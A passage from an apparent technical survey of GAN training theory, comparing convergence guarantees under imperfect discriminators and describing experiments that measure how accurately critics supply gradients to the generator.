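| Concave | One step each, generator step size of order eps^4 without noise | eps^-6; eps^-8 | A small gradient of the Moreau envelope, on average |
| Concave | Extragradient with momentum and a moving reference point | eps^-3; eps^-6 | The same |
| Smooth only | Any schedule that reaches a gap of eps_D | No general bound | An envelope gradient down to about 2 sqrt(l eps_D) |

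## GANs for which a full guarantee has been proved

The survey *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that when both players are neural networks, the adversarial loss is nonconvex in theta and nonconcave in phi, and the classical conditions for global convergence fail. Full guarantees therefore exist only for GANs with a specially built loss or very simple networks. Theorems that cover training closer to ordinary practice give weaker guarantees.

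### A regularised transport loss

Sanjabi and colleagues allow a generator of any depth. Their loss is the regularised transport cost, which is smooth and has a gradient bias of order sqrt(eps_D/lambda). Each generator step works as follows:

1. Train the discriminator functions u and v until their gap is at most eps_D.
2. Draw S new noise inputs and S new real samples, and form all S^2 pairs.
3. Give each pair the weight w that u and v imply, multiply it by the theta-gradient of the pair's transport cost, and average over the pairs.
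4. Move theta against this average.

Drawing new samples in step 2 keeps the average unbiased for the current u and v. The S^2 pairs share samples, so the variance falls only in proportion to 1/S.

Let F be the initial excess of Phi, sigma^2 the variance of the averaged gradient and zeta a bound on its bias (delta in the paper). Theorem 4.2 has two cases. If T is below 2 F L/sigma^2, the step size is 1/L and

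average of E ||grad Phi||^2 <= 2 F L/T + sigma^2 + zeta^2.

For longer runs the step size is sqrt(2F/(L sigma^2 T)) and

average of E ||grad Phi||^2 <= sigma sqrt(8 F L/T) + zeta^2.

These are the bounds of the biased-descent theorem with m = 0. The first case matters only when the gradient has little noise. With F = 1 and L = 2, the bound switches from the first case to the second at T = 4 if sigma^2 = 1, and at T = 40,000 if sigma^2 = 0.0001.

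Inserting the smoothness constant and the bias bound gives a complete budget. One example uses the norm regulariser, F = 1, sigma^2 = 1, a target eps of 0.1, and a cost function whose theta-gradient has root mean square 1 and changes at a rate of at most 1. Each term gets half of eps^2.

| lambda | L | Generator steps | Largest average gap eps_D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 640,000 | 0.0025 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 32 million | 0.000025 |

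The gap only has to meet this limit on average, as in the biased-descent theorem. For example, with lambda = 1, the gap could be 0.001 at nine steps out of ten and 0.016 at the tenth.

Sanjabi and colleagues call this convergence global, meaning that it holds from any starting point, but the end point is still only a stationary point. The constants also have to hold for every theta that training visits. According to the paper, they do for a smooth cost and a smooth generator if theta stays in a bounded set, but no step of the algorithm keeps it there.

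With the Sinkhorn loss, which removes the distortion from a large lambda at the true solution, the generator descends

2 d(generated, real) - d(generated, generated),

where d is the regularised transport cost. Each of the two terms needs its own discriminator. If each gradient has bias at most zeta and variance at most sigma^2, the combination has bias at most 3 zeta and variance at most 5 sigma^2, and Theorem 4.2 applies with these values. The squared floor is nine times higher, so restoring the old floor requires gaps nine times smaller.

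In the earlier example, the noise and the data were each -1 or 1 and the generator output theta x. At lambda = 1 the regularised cost had its only stationary point at theta = 0. The slope of the Sinkhorn loss there is

2 theta tanh(theta^2/lambda) - 2 tanh(theta/lambda),

which is zero at 1, -1 and 0 for every lambda. The point 0 is now a local maximum, so descent from any other start reaches a perfect generator.

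The paper defines the Sinkhorn loss using only the transport part of d, and incorrectly states that dropping the regulariser leaves the gradient unchanged. In this example, at lambda = 1 and theta = 0.5, the gradient of the full cost is 0.04 and the gradient of the transport part is -0.36. The algorithm uses the gradient of the full cost, so the guarantee applies to the loss that keeps the regulariser.

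In 2018 Sanjabi and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10, with L1 and cosine distances as transport costs. On MNIST, costs computed on learned features gave better digits than costs computed on pixels, and the Sinkhorn loss gave clearer digits than the plain regularised cost. On CIFAR-10 the plain cost could not produce good images even after careful tuning. With the Sinkhorn loss and learned features, the inception score, an automatic rating of image quality, rose faster than for three competing methods, including the Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty, with the same architecture and a batch size of 150.

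These results do not test the theorem directly, because it assumes a fixed cost. The learned features came from another network that was occasionally updated adversarially, and each update changed the cost and therefore Phi.

### A one-layer generator and a matched discriminator

Kontonis, Liu and Tzamos (2020) prove in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of SGD in GANs* that training with the original GAN loss recovers the data distribution for a much simpler generator. The real samples have the form h(W* z), where z is a vector of d independent standard normal numbers, W* is an unknown d by d matrix and h is a known function. The generator is h(W z) with its own matrix W. If h is the identity, the task is to learn the covariance of a Gaussian. The function h may contain several layers if their weights are known.

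The function h must be invertible on some region R, and W* z must fall in R with a probability q that does not shrink as d grows. For a sample x with y = h^(-1)(x) in R, the discriminator outputs

D(x) = sigmoid(y^T A y + r),

where the symmetric matrix A and the number r are its parameters. For all other samples it outputs 1/2. On R, the vector y comes from one of two Gaussians with mean zero, with covariance S* = W* W*^T for real samples and S = W W^T for generated ones. The logarithm of the ratio of their densities is a quadratic function of y, so the family contains the optimal discriminator on this region, with A* = (S^(-1) - S*^(-1))/2.

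The loss is now that of a logistic regression whose inputs are the entries of y y^T. Its second derivative in a direction (dA, dr) is minus the average of D (1 - D)(y^T dA y + dr)^2 over real and generated samples in R. If A and r stay bounded, D (1 - D) is not small for most samples, and a quadratic function of a Gaussian vector is rarely close to zero. Kontonis and colleagues conclude that the loss is strongly concave on a bounded set of A and r, and they project the discriminator back onto this set during training.

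The concavity constant is claimed not to depend on d, but this fails in one direction. Suppose that W = W* = I and h is invertible everywhere. Adding a·I to A and subtracting a·d from r changes y^T A y + r by a·(||y||^2 - d), which is typically about a·sqrt(2d), while the parameters move a distance of about a·d. The curvature per unit distance in this direction is 1/(d + 1). Writing the discriminator's input as y^T A y - trace(A) + r' removes this low-curvature direction, so the problem comes from the parametrisation.

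The condition on q is more restrictive than it seems. Kontonis and colleagues give ReLU as an example of a partly invertible function, since it is invertible where every coordinate is positive. If W* = I, all coordinates are positive with probability 2^(-d), or about 0.001 for d = 10. Their lower bound on the concavity constant contains a factor that is exponentially small in 1/q. The theorem is therefore most useful for functions invertible everywhere, such as the sigmoid.

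At each generator step, the algorithm restarts the discriminator, gives it about d^2/eps^2 single-sample updates, updates W once using one noise input, and projects W onto a convex set around the identity. Training takes about d^2/eps^4 generator steps, and so about d^4/eps^6 updates in total, ignoring logarithmic factors. The covariance S* must be within a constant distance of the identity, because a generator far from the data would put almost no samples in R. A preliminary estimate from about d^2 samples can transform the problem to meet this condition. The printed algorithm takes the generator's gradient from log D, but the proof uses log(1 - D), so the theorem covers the original loss but not the non-saturating one.

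For most GANs a stationary point need not be a good generator. Here it is one, because the gradient has an explicit form:

grad Phi(W) = (S*^(-1) W - (W^T)^(-1)) M,

where M is the average of D z z^T over noise inputs with W z in R, under the optimal discriminator. The smallest eigenvalue of M stays above a positive constant on the projection set. A small gradient therefore forces the first factor to be small, and multiplying that factor by W^T gives S*^(-1) S - I. So the generator's covariance is close to the true one, and the generated distribution is within order eps of the data in total variation distance. In one dimension with true variance 1, the gradient is (W - 1/W) M, which is zero only at W = 1 and W = -1. Both values give the correct distribution. Kontonis and colleagues argue separately that the boundary of the projection set adds no bad stationary points.

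### How accurate that discriminator must be

The proof finishes with a lemma on projected stochastic gradient descent with biased gradients. Let G be the largest norm of grad Phi, zeta the bias and B the mean squared size of the sampled gradient. After a number of steps of order F L B/eps^4, the lemma gives a randomly chosen iterate that is stationary to accuracy of order

eps + sqrt(G zeta).

Kontonis and colleagues train the discriminator until zeta is of order eps, and conclude that the generator reaches accuracy of order eps. The lemma supports only accuracy of order sqrt(eps), because of the term sqrt(G zeta). With G = 1 and zeta = 0.01, that term is 0.1.

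With the lemma as stated, the discriminator would need a bias of order eps^2. The number of real samples would rise from d^2/eps^2 to d^2/eps^4, and the number of updates from d^4/eps^6 to d^4/eps^8. For d = 10 and eps = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, training would need a million real samples instead of 10,000.

A bias vector e changes the decrease in Phi at each step by the step size times <grad Phi, e>. The proof in Appendix D.4 of the paper loses accuracy by bounding this inner product by G zeta. The inner product is also at most ||grad Phi||^2/2 + zeta^2/2, and the decrease in Phi from the step offsets the first term. Without a projection, this argument is the biased-descent theorem, and a bias of order eps is enough.

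The projection creates a second difficulty. The proof assumes that the average of the projected steps differs from the projection of the average step by no more than the bias, but noise can make them differ even without bias. Suppose a single parameter must stay at or above 0, currently equals 0, and receives a gradient of 1 or -1 with equal probability. The average gradient is zero, but the average projected step is half the step size.

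The Moreau envelope resolves both difficulties. Let W' minimise Phi(U) + L ||U - W||^2 over U in the projection set, and let the envelope Phi_s(W) be the minimum value. Since W' lies in the set, projecting the new iterate cannot move it farther from W', so the envelope proof for weakly convex objectives still applies. The remaining step is to bound the average of <g, W' - W>, where g is a sampled gradient.

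Smoothness of Phi and the definition of W' imply that <grad Phi(W), W' - W> is at most -L ||W' - W||^2. The bias adds at most zeta ||W' - W||, which is at most (L/2) ||W' - W||^2 + zeta^2/(2L). The gradient of Phi_s has norm 2L ||W' - W||, so on average a step of size eta gives

E Phi_s(W_new) <= Phi_s(W) - (eta/4) ||grad Phi_s(W)||^2 + eta zeta^2 + eta^2 L B.

Adding up over T steps and choosing the best eta gives

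average of E ||grad Phi_s||^2 <= 8 sqrt(F L B/T) + 4 zeta^2.

The bias now enters as zeta^2, so the discriminator needs accuracy of order eps instead of eps^2. The number of generator steps is still of order F L B/eps^4. The distributions at the nearly stationary point W' and the nearby point W are both close to the data.

The proof that d^2/eps^2 real samples are enough has a further gap. The algorithm draws its real samples once and reuses them at every generator step, but the bound on the discriminator's error holds for a W chosen independently of the samples, and from the second step on W depends on them. Drawing new samples at each step would fix this but raise the total to about d^4/eps^6. Another repair needs fewer samples. The real samples affect the loss only through the average of log D, which does not involve W, so a bound on the error in the gradient of this average that holds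 for all allowed A and r at once would cover every W. With about d^2 parameters, order d^2/eps^2 samples should be enough for such a bound. The inner loop would have to pick stored samples at random instead of reading them once in a fixed order.

### A Wasserstein-type GAN that matches second moments

Lei, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *SGD Learns One-Layer Networks in WGANs*, also recover a one-layer generator, with a critic that needs just one training step. Their generator is h(A z), where h acts on each coordinate separately and A is now the generator's matrix. The critic scores a sample x by x^T V x, with a penalty ||V||^2/2 in place of the Lipschitz constraint. Its best V is the difference between the second-moment matrices of the real and generated samples, E[x x^T]. Substituting it gives

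Phi(A) = (1/2) || E_data[x x^T] - E_gen[x x^T] ||^2.

The generated distribution depends on A only through A A^T, whose entries are the inner products of the rows of A. If the rows have length 1, entry (j, k) of the generated second-moment matrix depends only on the inner product of rows j and k. For tanh, the sigmoid and leaky ReLU, the entry strictly increases with this inner product, so only the correct inner product gives the correct entry. Phi is nonconvex in A, but if z has as many coordinates as x, every point where the gradient is zero and no direction curves downwards is a global minimum. Lei and colleagues conclude that alternating descent and ascent finds the true A A^T. They first learn the row lengths in a simpler game with a linear or rectified linear critic.

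The critic's problem has condition number 1, and one ascent step of size 1 takes V from any starting value to the best V for the current batch. Gemp and Mahadevan (2018) showed that single-step descent-ascent diverges for a linear generator and a quadratic critic, which Kontonis and colleagues cite as strong evidence that GANs need nested training. The theorem of Lei and colleagues shows that GANs do not always need it, since their penalty makes one critic step as good as many.

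The remaining error comes from the samples. Each iteration uses the same batch of m generated samples to train the critic and to update the generator. Lei and colleagues note that this makes the objective a biased estimate of Phi and prove that the bias is harmless for large enough m. Expanding the square shows that the bias adds the total variance of the entries of x x^T, divided by 2m, to the objective. Using a second, independent batch for the generator would remove the bias, because the generator's gradient is linear in V and V is correct on average. Error from the finite set of n real samples would remain. Taking n of order d/eps^2, up to logarithms, makes the estimated second-moment matrix accurate to a relative error of eps. This sample size matches a known lower bound for learning one-layer generators. The algorithm also adds random noise to the generator's updates, which lets it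 leave saddle points.

Lei and colleagues also show how much their result depends on its special structure. For losses that are linear in the maximising variable and contain a single layer of ReLUs in the minimising variable, even deciding whether a stationary point exists is NP-hard.

### Convergence near an equilibrium

For more general networks, many results describe only what happens near a point where both players could rest. Heusel and colleagues (2017) proved that two-time-scale training converges to such a point if both step sizes shrink at suitable rates and the generator's shrinks faster. They need three more assumptions:

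- For each fixed theta, continuous training of the discriminator settles at some phi*(theta), which changes by at most a constant times the change in theta.
- Continuous training of the generator against phi*(theta) settles at some theta.
- The parameters of both networks stay bounded.

This theorem has no discriminator gap because the ratio of the step sizes goes to zero, so the discriminator's lag vanishes. With a shared loss, however, the assumption about the generator requires that exact descent on Phi already converges from the region where training starts. Sanjabi and colleagues point out that such stability is hard to obtain unless the loss is convex-concave, at least locally. The toy GAN with mu > 0 meets all the conditions, since the critic converges to (theta - a)/mu and the generator then converges to a. With mu = 0 and theta above a, the critic's weight grows without limit, so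 the first assumption fails.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2017) and Mescheder and colleagues (2017) examined constant step sizes. As Lei and colleagues summarise these results, training converges locally for small enough step sizes if every eigenvalue of a certain matrix has a negative real part. The matrix contains the derivatives of both players' updates at the equilibrium. For the toy GAN, theta changes at rate -phi and phi at rate theta - a - mu phi, so the matrix is

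[ 0, -1 ; 1, -mu ].

Its eigenvalues solve s^2 + mu s + 1 = 0. For mu between 0 and 2 their real part is -mu/2, so the pair spirals inwards. For mu = 0 they are i and -i, and the pair circles forever. In 2018 Mescheder and colleagues used almost the same example to show that convergence can fail without regularisation. In their version the data are at one point, the generated samples are at another, and the discriminator is linear.

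*Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) applies this test to a new remedy, which penalizes the generator, with strength alpha, for differing from a running average of its own past parameters. The toy model has three variables, one each for the generator, the discriminator and the average. The paper proves that, in continuous training, all three eigenvalues have negative real parts for every alpha > 0 and all positive learning rates. With discrete steps and a slowly changing average, the discriminator's learning rate must also stay below about alpha/c^2, where c is the strength of the coupling between the generator and discriminator in the toy loss. This limit follows from the determinant of the update matrix, as it did for the toy GAN.

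None of these local theorems gives the size of the region from which training converges.

### Wide networks that follow a limit and oscillate

Delgadino, Suassuna and Cabrera (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Networks*, study the original Wasserstein GAN with weight clipping, but with plain stochastic gradient descent instead of RMSProp. Each network has one hidden layer of N neurons. As N grows, the neurons' parameters behave like two clouds of particles whose motion follows a pair of differential equations. If the network and the equations start from the same parameters, the expected squared distance between the real parameters and the equations' solution is at most a constant divided by N over any fixed span of training time.

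Here, the algorithm converges to its limiting equations, whose solutions need not approach the data. Clipping makes these equations discontinuous and can push the critic's neurons onto the edge of the allowed range, collapsing their distribution in finite time. After that, even a very wide critic can no longer approximate general functions.

An explicit example shows what can follow. The data are -1 and 1 in equal amounts. The generator outputs -1 with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(-g)), where g is its only parameter. The critic scores x by max(omega x, 0), with omega between -1 and 1. The loss is (1/2 - p) omega, so the generator is perfect at g = 0. If the critic learns gamma times as fast as the generator, the quantity

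2 cosh(g) + omega^2/gamma

stays constant until omega reaches its limit. Delgadino and colleagues show that every run ends in a periodic orbit on which |g| is at most arccosh(1 + 1/(2 gamma)). For gamma = 1 this bound is 0.96, so p can swing between 0.28 and 0.72. For gamma = 10 it is 0.31, and p stays between 0.42 and 0.58. A faster critic reduces the oscillation but never removes it.

The loss is linear in omega, so nothing damps the motion. Subtracting a penalty (mu/2) omega^2 makes the previously conserved quantity fall at a rate of at least 2 mu omega^2, and the orbit shrinks to g = 0. The theorems of the previous sections rule out such orbits with a similar assumption, that the loss is strongly concave in phi.

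### Convex-concave games

If the loss is convex in theta and concave in phi, the classical theory applies, and recent papers have used it for GAN-like problems. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) trains a model of an environment against a critic in a game of this form. If both players use no-regret algorithms, whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight, their time-averaged strategies approach a saddle point. The error after T rounds is of the order of the two players' total regrets divided by T, so it shrinks like 1/sqrt(T) when the regrets grow like sqrt(T).

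The averaging is essential because in the toy GAN with mu = 0 and alternating updates, theta circles a forever, but its average converges to a. The average converges because the critic's total movement equals its step size times the sum of theta - a, and that movement stays bounded. For a deep generator the loss is not convex in the weights, so averaging the weights of different iterates has no such guarantee.

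Zeng, Lei and Ying (2026), in *Generalization Analysis of Biased Stochastic Gradient Methods for Minimax Problems*, study how well biased descent-ascent performs on new data after training on n examples. They measure how much the final parameters change when one training example changes. For smooth convex-concave losses, they prove that the excess risk of the averaged parameters is of order 1/sqrt(n), the best possible rate, using a step size of order 1/sqrt(T), where the number of steps T is about n.

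The bias in this theorem comes from clipping large gradients or from estimating gradients by finite differences, and it can affect both players. A suboptimal discriminator does not count as bias, because each player's gradient is evaluated at the opponent's current parameters. GANs appear in the paper only as motivation. The toy GAN satisfies the theorem's conditions if both parameters stay bounded, but a neural GAN does not.

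*Dictionary-Transform Generative Adversarial Networks* (2025) also covers finite samples. Its generator multiplies the noise by a matrix, and its critic multiplies its input by another matrix before scoring it. The loss on N samples differs from the true loss by at most order 1/sqrt(N) for all allowed matrices at once, and the equilibria of the sampled game approach those of the true game. The theorem does not establish whether training reaches the equilibria of either game.

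The table compares the training guarantees. An entry of "local" means that the guarantee holds only if training starts close enough to an equilibrium.

| Source | Loss | Generator | Discriminator | Error allowed | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanjabi and colleagues | Regularised transport cost or Sinkhorn loss | Any depth, with bounded and smooth derivatives | Any functions with a small enough gap | Average gap eps_D, for a squared bias of order eps_D/lambda | From any start, a stationary point up to the floor, in order eps^-4 steps |
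| Kontonis and colleagues | Original GAN loss | One unknown layer, h(W z) | Sigmoid of a quadratic form, matched to the generator | Bias of order eps, with the sharper lemma | Data distribution to within order eps, in order d^2 eps^-4 generator steps |
| Lei and colleagues | Penalised difference in average scores | One layer | Quadratic | None from training; errors from finite samples only | Global recovery of A A^T in polynomial time |
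| Heusel and colleagues | General | Must settle under the optimal discriminator | Must settle for each theta | A lag that vanishes as the step sizes shrink | Local limit |
| Nagarajan and Kolter; Mescheder and colleagues | Original or Wasserstein, suitably regularised | General | General | No explicit limit | Local convergence for small steps |
| *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* | Toy loss with a self-distillation penalty | One parameter and its running average | One parameter | No explicit limit | Local convergence in continuous time |
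| Delgadino and colleagues | Wasserstein with clipping | One wide hidden layer | One wide hidden layer | Any fixed ratio of training speeds | Follows the limiting equations for a finite time, with squared error of order 1/N; the example oscillates forever |
| *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* | Convex-concave | Convex problem | Concave problem, Lipschitz critic | Regret of both players | Time averages approach a saddle point at rate regret/T |
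| Zeng and colleagues | Smooth and convex-concave | Convex problem | Concave problem | Bias from clipping or finite differences | Averaged parameters with excess risk of order 1/sqrt(n) |

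## Testing the assumptions on a trained network

None of the full guarantees covers an ordinary deep GAN. But the biased-descent theorem depends on only a few numbers, which anyone with saved checkpoints of a run can estimate.

### Measuring the bias at a frozen generator

The measurement has five steps:

1. Save both networks at several points in the run, including late ones.
2. At each checkpoint, freeze the generator and train a copy of the discriminator for much longer, with the run's own loss and penalty and new generated samples at every step. Stop when the generator's gradient under the copy no longer changes. Call this gradient r, the reference.
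3. On one large set of noise inputs, compute r and the gradient g that the run's own discriminator gives. Record both norms and the cosine of the angle between them.
4. Repeat step 3 on independent batches to separate bias from sampling noise.
5. Fit m and zeta squared across the checkpoints.

Step 2 tracks the gradient because the loss can converge before the gradient stops improving. In *Kantorovich Strikes Back! Wasserstein GANs are not Optimal Transport?*, Korotin, Kolesov and Burnaev (2022) trained critics on problems with a known correct gradient. The critic's gradient sometimes kept improving after the training loss had converged.

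Let s be the ratio ||g||/||r|| and c the cosine. The relative squared bias is then

||g - r||^2/||r||^2 = 1 + s^2 - 2 s c.

For s = 1 and c = 0.94, m is 0.12. For s = 2.2 and the same c, m is 1.7, too large for the biased-descent theorem, which needs m below 1. But multiplying g by c/s reduces the error to 1 - c^2, again 0.12. A smaller step size has the same effect, so an error in the length of g is easy to correct, unlike an error in its angle. RMSProp and Adam already divide out a constant scale error.

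Sampling noise inflates the measured bias. If the difference between the two gradients has variance 1 per noise input, a batch of 100 adds 0.01 to its squared length, as much as a real bias of 0.1 would. Using the same noise inputs for g and r cancels part of this error. Computing the difference on two independent batches and taking the inner product of the two results removes the rest, because this product equals the squared bias on average. The same method works for ||r||^2.

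One can estimate sigma squared by keeping both networks fixed, drawing many batches of the size used in training, and averaging the squared distance of each batch's gradient from the mean gradient across batches. An estimate that keeps growing as more batches are added suggests heavy-tailed gradient noise, as in the Cauchy analysis of the non-saturating loss.

Suppose three checkpoints give these values:

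| Checkpoint | Squared norm of r | Squared bias |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 4 | 0.42 |
| Middle | 1 | 0.12 |
| Late | 0.25 | 0.045 |

All three checkpoints lie on the line with m = 0.1 and zeta^2 = 0.02, so the error floor is 0.02/0.9 = 0.022, which corresponds to a gradient norm of 0.15. The column totals hide this floor, because the total squared bias is 11 per cent of the total squared gradient, which would also fit m = 0.11 and zeta = 0. Those values don't fit the late checkpoint, where the ratio is 18 per cent. Estimating zeta requires checkpoints from a run that has reached small gradients.

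The copies allow three more checks. Moving theta slightly, retraining the copy, and dividing the change in r by the distance moved gives only a lower limit on L, but a ratio that grows as the distance shrinks indicates a kink. For the one-point Wasserstein GAN, with Phi = |theta|, the ratio is 20 for a move of 0.1 across zero and 200 for a move of 0.01.

The copy's training curve provides a test of the PL condition in phi. Under this condition, the squared norm of the discriminator's gradient, divided by twice the gap between the current loss and its maximum, is at least mu at every step. The test uses the copy's final loss as the maximum. Because that loss is a little below the true maximum, the test overestimates mu.

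A final test is to train two copies of the discriminator from different initial weights. If they reach the same loss but give the generator different gradients, then either a small optimality gap does not guarantee an accurate gradient, or several discriminators attain the maximum and Phi is not differentiable at that generator.

### A reference gradient that disappears

Arjovsky and Bottou carried out part of this test in 2017, when they trained new discriminators against frozen generators. The discriminators reached near-perfect accuracy, and the norm of the generator's gradient under the original loss decayed quickly, in the best case by five orders of magnitude after 4,000 discriminator iterations.

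In such a run, r is almost zero, so no m below 1 fits, and zeta has to be as large as ||g|| itself.

With the non-saturating loss, the gradient grew instead, except when the generator had already converged. Updates using this gradient made the samples noticeably worse. Step 2 has no stopping point in this case because the gradient never settles.

### Why the copy is only a stand-in

If the copy's own bias has norm e, the true bias is within e of the measured bias, and e cannot be measured from the copy. In the toy GAN at theta = 5, the correct critic weight was 4, but unlimited training on the unlucky sample led to 3.8. Measured against that copy, a run with phi = 3 appears to have a bias of -0.8 instead of -1. Ten copies trained on that sample from different initial weights would all reach 3.8.

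The run's generator settles at 3.1, where a copy of the discriminator trained on the run's own real samples gives a gradient of exactly zero. A copy trained on held-out real samples would reveal the problem. If those samples had a mean of 3, the gradient at 3.1 would be 0.2. Held-out samples also have sampling error, so several sets are better than one.

Thanh-Tung, Tran and Venkatesh (2019), in *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks*, argue that for the original loss the problem is more serious than sampling error. A finite set of real samples and a finite set of generated ones share no points, with probability 1, even if the two distributions are identical. A flexible enough discriminator can therefore separate the sets perfectly, even though the correct output for identical distributions is 0.5 everywhere. In their experiment, a small network trained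 for 10,000 iterations on samples from two Gaussians overfitted even when the sample was large enough to characterise both distributions well. Its scores looked very different from those of the true optimal discriminator. Drawing new generated samples at every step reduces the overfitting, but the real samples stay fixed, so the loss on held-out real data should determine how long to train the copy.

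The copy also has the same architecture as the original, so the test measures only how far the original was from the best discriminator of that architecture. A network too small to represent the ideal discriminator can therefore pass. Repeating the test with a larger copy reveals part of this error.

Even very long training may not bring the critic close to optimal. In *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021) trained a critic with a gradient penalty for 300,000 updates, in batches of 64, on two fixed sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The exact Wasserstein distance between the sets, computed by linear programming, was 41.21. The critic's estimate was about a tenth of that across a range of penalties, learning rates and architectures. The critic also underestimated the distance in a two-dimensional test, where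 the true distance was 6.92 times its estimate after a Wasserstein GAN had learned a mixture of eight Gaussians.

These estimates are hard to interpret. The penalty enforces the slope limit only loosely, so Stanczuk and colleagues corrected each estimate by dividing it by the steepest slope they found at the sampled points. A critic with the correct slope of 1 almost everywhere and a slope of 10 at a single sampled point would also give an estimate ten times too small, although nearly every generated sample would receive the correct gradient. The experiment shows that the critics were not optimal, but it does not measure the bias.

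### Critics with a known correct gradient

Korotin and colleagues measured the gradient directly. They start from a "funnel" function,

u(x) = the minimum over n of ||x - a_n|| + b_n,

where each a_n is the centre of a funnel and b_n its height. The slope of u has size 1 almost everywhere. They then move every sample of a starting distribution some way towards its funnel's centre, along the line on which u falls fastest. No cheaper way of transporting the samples exists, because every 1-Lipschitz critic gives a lower bound on the cost and u attains it. Since every sample moves, all optimal critics also have the same gradient at the samples.

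For images, the starting distribution was the 3,072-dimensional output of a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, with a little added noise. These images served as the real data, and the moved versions served as the generated samples. Each critic trained on a fixed pair of distributions until its agreement with the correct gradient stopped improving. The cosine compares the critic's gradients with the correct gradients over all generated samples. The last two critics in the table replace the Lipschitz constraint with calculations on a batch.

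| Critic | Cosine, 1 funnel | Cosine, 16 funnels | Distance, 1 funnel (true 29.66) | Distance, 16 funnels (true 18.82) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight clipping | 0.25 | 0.33 | far above 100 | far above 100 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.36 | 0.35 | 20.44 | 13.26 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.94 | 0.92 | 66.25 | 36.16 |
| c-transform on batches | 0.59 | 0.38 | 15.90 | 4.21 |
| Exact transport between batches | 0.78 | 0.55 | 31.16 | 25.34 |

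In the one-funnel case, the exact batch method estimates the distance to within about 5 per cent, but its gradient is less accurate than that of the gradient penalty, which overestimates the distance by more than a factor of two. The accuracy of the distance estimate is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of the gradient, which is what the generator uses.

The gradient penalty's error is mostly in scale. Korotin and colleagues also report the squared error of its slopes, which is 1.79 with one funnel. The correct slopes have size 1, so if the critic's slopes have size s, solving 1 + s^2 - 2(0.94)s = 1.79 gives s = 2.23. The distance estimate is too large by the same factor, 66.25/29.66 = 2.23. The slope and distance factors are 2.0 and 1.9 with 16 funnels, and 3.7 and 3.6 with one funnel on a benchmark of celebrity faces. These critics resemble a nearly correct critic multiplied by a constant,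 and a smaller generator step size can compensate for that constant.

The error in direction is larger on harder problems. On pairs of synthetic distributions in 128 dimensions, the cosine for the gradient penalty was 0.92 with 4 funnels and 0.56 with 256. After the best rescaling, 0.56 corresponds to m = 0.69, which roughly triples the number of generator steps in the noiseless theorem. With 256 funnels, the cosine for the c-transform critic was about -0.55, so a generator that followed its gradients would tend to move its samples away from the data.

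A high cosine over samples does not guarantee a good gradient for the generator's parameters, because that gradient combines the slopes from all the samples. Suppose the generator can only shift all its samples together along a line. If the correct slope is 1 at 52 per cent of the samples and -1 at the rest, the correct gradient is 0.04. A critic with slopes of 0.9 and -1.1 at those samples has a cosine of 0.995 with the correct slopes, but it gives a gradient of -0.06, which has the wrong sign. This is why the frozen-generator test compares gradients in theta.

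Korotin and colleagues do not know how well their funnel problems represent real GAN training, and they did not train generators with these critics. Each entry comes from a single training run.

### Accurate distances and blurry images

The c-transform method computes the largest score that the transport problem allows for each sample on one side of the batch, given the critic's scores on the other side. In *How Well Do WGANs Estimate the Wasserstein Metric?*, Mallasto, Montúfar and Gerolin (2019) tested it against weight clipping and the gradient penalty. They split each dataset in two, trained critics on 500 pairs of batches of 64 images, and compared the estimates on 100 new pairs with those of an accurate solver. On CIFAR-10 the average error was 1.5 for the c-transform and about 27 for each of the other methods. The short training favours the c-transform, since in a further experiment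 the other two had not fully converged after 15,000 iterations.

They then trained full GANs on celebrity faces for 50,000 generator steps, with five critic steps per generator step. The c-transform still tracked the distance between batches far better, but the faces it generated were blurry and looked like averages of groups of faces. The gradient penalty produced the best images. Stanczuk and colleagues found the same with a stronger architecture.

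Part of the reason is that the distance between two batches is a poor estimate of the distance between the distributions they are drawn from. Stanczuk and colleagues extrapolated that, for Gaussian data in 20 dimensions, reducing the error to 0.1 would take more than 10^20 samples. On celebrity faces, a batch that repeats the average face is on average closer to a random real batch than a second real batch is. Minimising the batch distance therefore favours a generator that produces averages. Bellemare and colleagues proved the same bias towards deterministic output for a coin flip.

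Stanczuk and colleagues think sampling is only part of the explanation. They replaced the critic with an exactly computed Sinkhorn loss between batches, which has little sampling error when the regularisation is strong. The images were still blurry and lacked variety. They attribute this to the transport cost, which compares images pixel by pixel, so two photographs of one person in different lighting can be further apart than photographs of different people. They conclude that Wasserstein GANs succeed because the critic fails to approximate the Wasserstein distance.

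This is a serious objection to the claim that a Wasserstein GAN works by descending the Wasserstein distance, at least for a theory that takes the optimal critic as its target. A defender can still answer that the biased-descent theorem does not use that claim. The theorem needs a smooth Phi and a generator gradient close to grad Phi. The maximum of the penalised loss over the critic's weights defines a Phi, whatever distance it measures, and the benchmark suggests that critics with a gradient penalty often give generator gradients in roughly the right direction. The blurry images do not contradict the theorem either, since a stationary point need not produce good samples.

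Under this defence, Phi is no longer the Wasserstein distance, so that distance's good properties, such as a useful slope between distributions that do not overlap, must be proved again for the network's own Phi. The usual algorithm also introduces a bias that more critic training cannot remove. The standard gradient penalty acts at random points between real and generated samples, so it depends on theta, but the generator's update leaves it out. If lambda is the strength of the penalty R, the envelope theorem puts -lambda times the theta-gradient of R into grad Phi, and omitting it leaves a bias of the same size. In the frozen-generator test, r should include this term, or the test will not detect the bias.

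The evidence conflicts on whether the loss tracks sample quality. Arjovsky and colleagues reported that the critic's loss correlated well with visual quality for all three architectures they tried, while the Jensen-Shannon estimate of a standard GAN stayed flat or rose as its samples improved. Stanczuk and colleagues used the gradient penalty and a later architecture, and saw the loss stay level while the faces got better. They also trained an original GAN on a low-dimensional task with a discriminator that was 1-Lipschitz by construction, and the GAN improved too, although the Jensen-Shannon divergence does not require that constraint. A limit on the critic's slope is one of the smoothness conditions of Chu and colleagues, so their theory explains this result better than the Wasserstein distance does.

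### Update ratios in practice

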